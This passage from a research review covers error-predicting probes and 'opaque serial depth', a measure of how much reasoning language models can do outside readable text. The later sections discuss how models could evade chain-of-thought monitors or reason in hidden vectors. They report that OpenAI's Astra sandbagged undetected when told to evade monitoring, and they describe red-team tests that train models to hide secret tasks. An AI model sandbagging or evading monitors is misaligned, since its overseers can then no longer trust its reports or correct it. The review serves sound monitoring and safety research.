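| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence, norm and final-layer network | 0.140 | 0.137 | 0.043 |
| Confidence, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and norm removed 60% of the raw correlation on average. Many studies of probes that predict errors don't make this correction, so their probes may largely detect information already available in the output. The remaining correlation in GPT-2 was a real signal, since a probe trained on shuffled labels scored only 0.014.

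The last row is a problem for the main measure. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across all tokens, and a monitor can calculate it from the output. Suppose the top choice has a probability of 50%. If one other token has the remaining 50%, the expected loss is 0.69. If 1,000 other tokens share that 50% equally, the expected loss is about 4.1. Confidence is the same in both cases, so a probe can score well by detecting only the spread. Controlling for entropy lowered Qwen's score to 0.103, about the level at which Carmichael considers the signal lost under the standard controls.

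### Eight sizes of Pythia

Comparing models from different developers can't isolate the effect of architecture, because their training differs too. Carmichael therefore relied mainly on Pythia, a family of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained in eight sizes on the same text in the same order. They also trained a second copy of each size on text without near-duplicates, and Carmichael included one of these copies. The last two columns give the correlation after steps 4 and 5.

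| Model | Layers | Heads | Width | Learning rate | Observability | With final-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.0006 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| **410M** | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.0003 | **0.105** | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.0003 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| **1.4B** | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.0002 | **0.106** | 0.003 |
| **1.4B, deduplicated** | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.0002 | **0.100** | -0.012 |
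| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.00012 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.00012 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, while the six other models score between 0.21 and 0.38. Size can't explain the difference, because the 1B model falls between the two low-scoring sizes and still scores in the higher range. Depth alone can't explain it either, because the deepest models also score in the higher range. In the low-scoring models, no layer gave a much better reading than the others.

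Carmichael also tried small nonlinear probes, which raised the score on test text from 0.126 to 0.139 in the 410M model and from 0.129 to 0.172 in the 1.4B model. The scores stayed low, so the use of a linear readout does not fully explain them. But the probes read one layer at a time, so they could miss a signal spread over several layers.

### A signal that fades during training

Pythia's saved checkpoints show when the difference appears. Carmichael compared the 1B and 1.4B models, which have the same width, and trained new probes at each checkpoint.

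| Training step | 1B: perplexity | 1B: observability | 1.4B: perplexity | 1.4B: observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,425 | 0.315 | 1,661 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 139 | 0.303 | 136 | 0.314 |
| 4,000 | 41.0 | 0.226 | 40.3 | 0.254 |
| 16,000 | 27.8 | 0.134 | 25.4 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 25.1 | 0.252 | 22.5 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 22.9 | 0.257 | 20.6 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 20.4 | 0.206 | 18.4 | 0.125 |
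| 143,000 | 20.6 | 0.246 | 18.4 | 0.106 |

Both models have a strong signal early in training and lose much of it by step 16,000. The signal then recovers in the 1B model but only briefly in the 1.4B model, even though the 1.4B model's predictions keep improving. Carmichael concludes that the 24-layer design can represent the signal but that training erases it.

However, the early and late signals may not be the same. At step 256 the models can barely predict text, so their errors are very different from those of a finished model. Early in training, language models rely mostly on how common each word is, according to work cited in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). An early probe might therefore detect rare words, a signal that could fade as the model learns to use context. Testing an early probe on later checkpoints would help show whether the signals are the same.

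The scores also fluctuate a lot during training. At step 64,000 the 1.4B model scored 0.214, higher than the final score of the 2.8B model, which Carmichael counts as having kept its signal. If training had stopped there, Carmichael would probably have counted the 1.4B model too.

A model might lose the signal because it has improved. If the activations show that a confident prediction is likely to be wrong, the model could lower its loss by being less confident. A model that learned to do this would have less of the signal for a probe to detect. But the 6.9B and 12B models also predict text well and still have the signal, so this can't be the whole explanation.

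### Does architecture determine the outcome?

The Pythia comparison is too small to establish Carmichael's claim that architecture "determines" whether training preserves the signal. Only the combination of 24 layers and 16 heads lost the signal. No other combination includes either number, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of head count, as Carmichael acknowledges. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also have the same numbers of layers and heads, which leaves only six distinct combinations.

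Carmichael calculates that a pair picked at random from the eight sizes would have a 1 in 28 chance of being the two lowest. That figure is valid only if the grouping by layers and heads was chosen before the results were known. Someone looking for a pattern afterwards could also have tried grouping by width, head size or learning rate.

Some training settings also differ. Carmichael says batch size varies across the family, but Biderman and colleagues used the same batch size for every model in the current release. The learning rate does vary, but it can't be the only cause, because the 410M and 1B models used the same rate and score very differently. According to a copy of Pythia's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the 1B model was the only one trained in bf16, a number format with a wider range but less precision than the fp16 used for the others. This weakens the comparison between the 1B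 and 1.4B models, but the number format can't explain the whole pattern, since the other five models that kept the signal used fp16.

The most important missing control is the training seed. Carmichael used seven seeds per model, but these changed only the probe's starting weights. The seven scores for the 410M model barely differ, which shows that the measurement is precise for that one trained model. A second 410M model trained from a different seed might give a different score.

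He and colleagues examined ten Pythia-160M runs that differed only in seed. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another. The size of the smallest sufficient set of heads they found also changed in 106 of 161 comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy.

Van der Wal and colleagues have already trained the models needed for a test. For each of five model sizes, including 410M, they released nine extra runs with different initial weights and a different arrangement of the training text. Two of the 410M runs were unstable, which leaves eight to compare with the ten 160M runs.

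Their own results could support either outcome. Probes for grammar and other linguistic properties gave similar results across seeds, which suggests readability can be stable. But runs that were identical except for the seed agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, so they don't all make the same errors. The deduplicated copies of the other seven sizes would provide further tests. No one seems to have published a replication with either set of models.

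### Llama, Qwen and Mistral

Carmichael found a similar split in other model families, but these comparisons are observational because the developers used different data and training methods. Qwen 2.5 scored between 0.21 and 0.28 at every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 scored 0.286 at 1 billion parameters and 0.091 at 3 billion, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.093. Further training to follow instructions changed most scores only slightly, which suggests the difference arises in the main training run.

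Models with the same shape can have very different scores. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B all have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, but they scored 0.313, 0.093 and 0.240 respectively. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M both have 24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 1,024, but GPT-2 Medium scored 0.290, almost three times as high as Pythia-410M.

Layer and head counts are therefore not enough to predict whether a model keeps the signal. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe changes which shapes lose it. The remaining claim is that shape matters within a given recipe, and the direct evidence for this comes from one model family. A proper test would train several models that differ only in depth and others that differ only in head count.

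### Other signals in the same models

Even when a model has a low score, a probe may be able to recover the right answer on trials that the model gets wrong. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) studied whether probes can recover a link between items that the prompt gave the model. In Pythia-1.4B, the model in which Carmichael's signal faded, the probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61%. By the end of training, the probe recovered the right link in 95% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with 17% for guessing. In Pythia-410M, which has the same number of layers and heads, the probe stayed near chance.

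The low-scoring Llama models also keep other signals. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. Given one altered and one unaltered problem, their best probe ranked the two correctly more than 98% of the time in every model, including the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

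But the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the altered step would lead to a wrong final answer, including on Qwen2.5-3B, whose instruction-tuned version Carmichael scored at 0.265. A model can therefore score well on Carmichael's measure and still provide no useful signal of coming errors on a particular task.

A probe's score also depends on the text used to train and test it. For GPT-2, a probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.288 on Wikipedia text, 0.539 on Python code and only 0.086 on a collection of web pages. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on C4, another collection of web text, failed on C4 itself, scoring -0.029. The Wikipedia probe scored 0.191 on the same text, so the signal was there but training on C4 didn't find it. The same could be true of Pythia-410M, so researchers should train probes for it on several kinds of text before concluding that it lacks the signal.

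### How many extra errors a monitor catches

To estimate the practical benefit, Carmichael compared two monitors on three question-answering tasks. One flagged the 20% of answers that the probe rated most suspicious, and the other flagged the 20% with the lowest confidence. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, errors that the probe caught and the confidence monitor missed made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors. Carmichael incorrectly sums this up as about one in eight of the errors that confidence misses.

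Flagging answers at random could produce a similar gain. A monitor that flags 20% of answers at random catches, on average, 20% of the errors that confidence misses. If confidence misses 60% of all errors, the random monitor catches another 12% of all errors, which is in the middle of Carmichael's range. Carmichael did not calculate this baseline for the question-answering tasks. For GPT-2's next-token predictions, where any token with above-median loss counted as an error, the probe caught an extra 14.9% and random flags would have caught 13.0%. At a flag rate of 10%, the figures were 10.8% and 8.1%.

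Losing the signal also made little difference to how many extra errors the probe caught. On next-token predictions at a 20% flag rate, the probe caught an extra 14.5% of errors in Mistral 7B and 11.6% in Llama 3.2 3B, although Mistral's observability is more than three times as high. Using both monitors also flags more answers in total. A fairer comparison would give the confidence monitor alone the same total number of flags, especially since its flags were more often correct than the probe's at every rate tested.

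The probe did worst on false answers that were fluent and confident, which are the errors people would most want to catch. In all three models tested, it was close to chance at identifying such answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Carmichael has not tested whether a model could learn to evade the probe.

Another possibility is that such probes mainly recognize hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this in a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before any answer appeared. Given one attempt that would succeed and one that would fail, it ranked them correctly 76% of the time, versus 52% for token confidence. On a second set of 1,164 questions, however, confidence combined with simple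 facts about the question, such as the number of proof steps needed, did about as well as the probe.

Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which removes the effect of question difficulty. The probe still ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detects something besides difficulty. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which means much of the evidence of an error was also in the visible text.

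## Opaque serial depth: how much reasoning can happen outside readable text

Text is much easier to monitor than activations. Leading language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI said in 2025 that these checks had helped it catch misbehaviour while training a model (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

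Chain-of-thought monitoring works partly because of the transformer's architecture. A transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each token, and it can carry a result from the last layer back to the first only by writing it as a token, which it then reads. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that long reasoning therefore has to pass through text.

The text can still be misleading. A model may write down one reason for an answer when a different one determined it, and reasoning short enough to fit in the layers need not appear in the text at all. Training can also change how a model uses its text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists four threats to monitoring: drift away from legible English, direct training pressure on the text, indirect effects of other training, and a move to reasoning in hidden vectors. Only the last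 is a choice of architecture, and only the last can be measured before a model exists.

### Counting the longest unreadable path

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, March 2026) proposes a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read.

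Counting layers gives a rough version of this. The table applies it to a model with 60 layers.

| Design | Longest unreadable path, in layers |
|---|---|
| Writes a token at each of 1,000 steps | 60 |
| Runs all its layers four times before each token | 240 |
| Passes a hidden vector, not a token, through 1,000 steps | 60,000 |

In the first design, attention also carries unreadable vectors from token to token, but this doesn't lengthen the path. Layer 30 can only use what earlier tokens had computed by the end of layer 29, so every path through the text moves up through the layers and ends after 60 of them.

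Layers are a poor unit for comparing designs, however, because it isn't clear what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore break a network down into elementary operations that take at most two numbers each. (Complexity theorists call the resulting diagram a circuit, which is a different thing from the learned circuits in earlier sections.) The depth of a function $f$ is then

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\text{ in }C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

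where $C$ is any diagram that computes $f$ and $P$ is any path through it from input to output. The size of the diagram may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that limit, a gigantic lookup table would make every function shallow.

No one knows how to find the shallowest diagram for a large network, but any correct diagram gives an upper bound on the network's opaque serial depth. The procedure for computing this bound starts at a readable node, such as an output token, and works backwards. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the depth of its deepest input, and stops at the next readable node. Adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ steps, so a sum of 1,152 numbers has a depth of only 11.

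Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small MLP that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

1. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, for a depth of 2.
2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds them up (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
3. The output multiplies (1) and adds (2), for a depth of 3.

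The total is 9. The same method, with tokens as the only readable nodes, gives these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where $T$ is the length of the text:

| Model | Formula | Depth at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370+8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036+10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482+16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322+20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Doubling the text's length adds only 8 to 20 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates these depths in seconds but overestimates them by about 28%.

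### How the bound grows in other designs

For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers and vectors of $D$ entries, processing a text of $T$ tokens, the bound on opaque serial depth grows like $L(\log T+\log D)$. Replacing written reasoning with hidden vectors multiplies this bound by the number of reasoning steps. Meta's experimental model COCONUT does this by feeding its final hidden vector back into its first layer. If a model can also store hidden vectors in a lasting memory and build on them later, its size and the length of its text no longer limit the depth.

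Recurrent layers add a step for every token, so the general bound on depth grows like $(L+T)\log D$. For many current recurrent designs, this bound is too high. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mamba and DeltaNet have an equivalent parallel calculation whose depth grows much more slowly than the length of the text. Depth is a property of the function a model computes, regardless of how engineers run it, so these models are only moderately deeper than transformers.

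Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times per token, multiply the opaque serial depth by the number of loops. Sharing one store of keys and values across the loops is a small change that can make them far deeper, because an early loop can then read what a late loop computed at the previous token. A path can return from a late loop to an early one at each new token, so the depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

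Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many MLPs for each token, are probably shallower than dense ones. Their program gave a depth of 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B, but much of that difference comes from the number of layers, which is 28 in the first and 48 in the second. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report later figures from the same program that show the opposite pattern, with a depth of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger, dense Gemma 4 31B. Whether a model uses experts therefore doesn't seem to predict its depth well.

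### DiffusionGemma: can people read the intermediate states?

All these numbers depend on which nodes count as readable. Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested this on a model where that choice changes the opaque serial depth more than twentyfold.

DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, does not write from left to right. It fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens, then revises all of them at every step, for up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and also one vector per position,

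$$s=\sum_v p_v\,e_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model currently gives to token $v$ and $e_v$ is that token's embedding. The vector is a blend of candidate tokens, so it can keep several options open at once.

| Model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, which DiffusionGemma is based on | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 |

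DiffusionGemma is thus either 1.1 or 28.6 times as deep as its relative. The higher figure assumes the model runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it about 7 to 10 times as deep.

To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues restricted the blend to tokens with a probability above 3%. Performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks did not fall. They then ran the model on 800 user prompts and compared those tokens with the finished text. Even in the earliest steps, over 85% matched or resembled a token within ten positions of the same place in the finished text. Most of what passes between steps therefore consists of guesses about the final text.

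This is good evidence that the blend carries few separate ideas, but it doesn't fully show that people can read it. The surviving tokens kept their exact probabilities, which could carry information that a list of tokens leaves out. The matching rule was also generous, since commas and common words can easily turn up within ten positions by chance.

Engels and colleagues also compared how well a monitor could infer facts about each model's reasoning from its full written response. The monitor did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. However, DiffusionGemma's responses ran over many canvases, and it reads each finished canvas as ordinary text before starting the next. Reasoning within a single canvas could be harder to monitor, and the experiment did not test that separately.

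Some case studies show what such a monitor could miss. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and to give the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth step, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning further along the canvas, then went back and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. A reader of the finished text couldn't tell that the reasoning came before the answer.

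In another case, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The calculation required the digit, but the final text doesn't include it, so a monitor would need the intermediate states to see it.

Engels and colleagues warn against assuming that future models will be as readable as DiffusionGemma, whose vectors stay close to words because they are built from token embeddings. A different design, a larger canvas or heavy training on outcomes alone could make the intermediate states much more opaque.

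### Natural-language nodes

A developer deciding whether to build a model can't run such tests, because there is nothing to test yet. Sheffield and colleagues, at the nonprofit Redwood Research, developed a version of the measure that avoids this problem. They published it first as a blog post in September 2026 and then as a paper in November. It replaces the question of whether people can read a node with the question of where the node came from. A node counts as natural-language-rooted if it meets three conditions:

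- The model learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, by imitating existing examples.
- The node outputs only tokens whose meanings come from that training. This excludes hidden vectors, blends of tokens and newly invented symbols.
- Developers have not retrained the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, for example as a code for its own activations.

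The longest path between such nodes is the model's NLS depth. Anyone who knows the planned architecture, training method and intended use can work it out before training.

In exchange for this convenience, the measure ignores most of what happens in later training. If reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, the measure still counts the tokens as rooted in natural language. Sheffield and colleagues designed it this way because a rule that depended on legibility would give developers a reason to train models to produce clean-looking text, which could make the text less honest.

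The two approaches give different results for DiffusionGemma. Engels and colleagues hold that tests on the finished model can justify treating its intermediate states as readable. Under the new definition, the blended vectors are opaque regardless of test results, so the model counts as deep. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that interpretability tools can replace written reasoning and expect the tools to work less well on larger models. Their definition still accepts diffusion models that pass only tokens between steps, although they suspect these models would also reason less legibly than ordinary ones.

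For a standard transformer with text length $S$, NLS depth is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 entries and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives $26\times(44+15+17)=1{,}976$. A detailed count gives 1,954. That is less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490, mainly because the newer definition allows more computation in a single operation. Figures from the two definitions therefore can't be compared directly.

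No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. If Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, instead passed hidden vectors through 1,000 steps, its depth would be nearly 2 million. The measure's flaws matter little when differences are this large, but they can distort comparisons between ordinary models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two iterative normalization procedures in each of its 61 layers, and each procedure adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. These procedures handle only 16 numbers at a time and have no learned weights, so they can't do any hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this fault in their definition.

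### What a design permits and what a model does

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on how much reasoning a model can do outside readable text, and a trained model may do less. Whether training a deep design produces long hidden reasoning depends on inductive bias, and a shallow design doesn't guarantee that the text is honest. For example, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, although by one count it is 28.6 times as deep.

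In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's model Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company's frontier models, including Astra, have a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Astra is nevertheless harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. The same document reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

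It isn't clear how much the architecture contributed. Pachocki said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. Looping adds hidden computation before each token, but so does making an ordinary model larger.

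Even a factor of two in depth might matter. In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Arike (2026) cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without writing anything down, measured by the time a person would need. If so, twice as many layers would make those tasks about six times as long. Arike has little confidence in the exact figure, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Arike also cites a more reassuring rough estimate, which suggests that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in one set of tests.

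Researchers also disagree about how low the depth has to be. Fabien Roger proposed a limit of 100,000 serial operations for models that rely mainly on text. By Roger's count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model could loop 250 times and stay within the limit. Geoffrey Irving objects that such a limit provides little assurance. Experts in complexity theory told him that a limit on a computation's depth rules out little unless it is very low.

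Ryan Greenblatt has raised a different concern, that the number of loops may be easy to increase in a finished model. A developer can't easily add layers to a finished transformer, but could run a looped one for more loops, perhaps after a little extra training. A low depth at release would then be weak evidence of a low depth a year later. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

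### What developers give up by avoiding latent reasoning

Reasoning in hidden vectors, known as latent reasoning, is attractive because writing a token discards most of what the model has computed. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token can carry at most 18 bits of information. The model's hidden vector has 1,152 entries of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. That is about 1,000 times as many, though much of that capacity may hold nothing useful for the next step.

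Engels and colleagues give as one reason to expect a shift to latent reasoning that tokens discard information. As a reason against it, they point out that models learn to reason in natural language from an enormous amount of human text, and finding something better would probably take a great deal more training.

Looping offers a more immediate saving because it gives a model more computation per token without adding weights to store, so a smaller model can match a larger one. Arike quotes an estimate that running a block of layers twice helps as much as having 1.38 times as many parameters. By that estimate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion. The extra pass still takes computation, so looping saves more in memory than in total cost.

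The gains from many loops are less certain. Arike's survey of the research, which an AI model compiled, includes these results:

| Looped model | Parameters | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro (2025) | up to 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Loopie (July 2026) | 20 billion, of which 2 billion are active | 2 |

In a 2026 experiment with 318-million-parameter models, ordinary looped transformers got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, although a more stable version trained with up to twelve. The largest of these models uses the fewest loops. This may be because extra parameters help more than extra loops for the same computation, an older finding that Loopie was designed to overcome.

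On this evidence, a developer that allowed two loops but ruled out dozens would give up little at present. Ruling out looping altogether could mean storing about 38% more parameters for the same performance, if the estimate Arike quotes holds at larger scales. The loss from ruling out models like COCONUT, which replace the written steps entirely, is harder to estimate because no one has published a comparison at the scale of today's leading models.

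### Reporting depth to outsiders

Developers know the opaque serial depth of their own models, but outsiders usually don't. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have AI companies publish it, with outside verification. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. They would include internal prototypes because a design is easier to drop at that stage. To protect trade secrets, a company could give the depth as a multiple of an open model's, and evaluators could verify it by interviewing staff instead of inspecting the architecture.

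Because depth does not show what a model has learned, Redwood Research also asks for direct tests. A team would give the model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then try to get it to complete both without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning. The team would start with a simple instruction, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to avoid detection, because without training it might hide its ability by failing on purpose.

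Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a developer that might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its written reasoning much harder to read.
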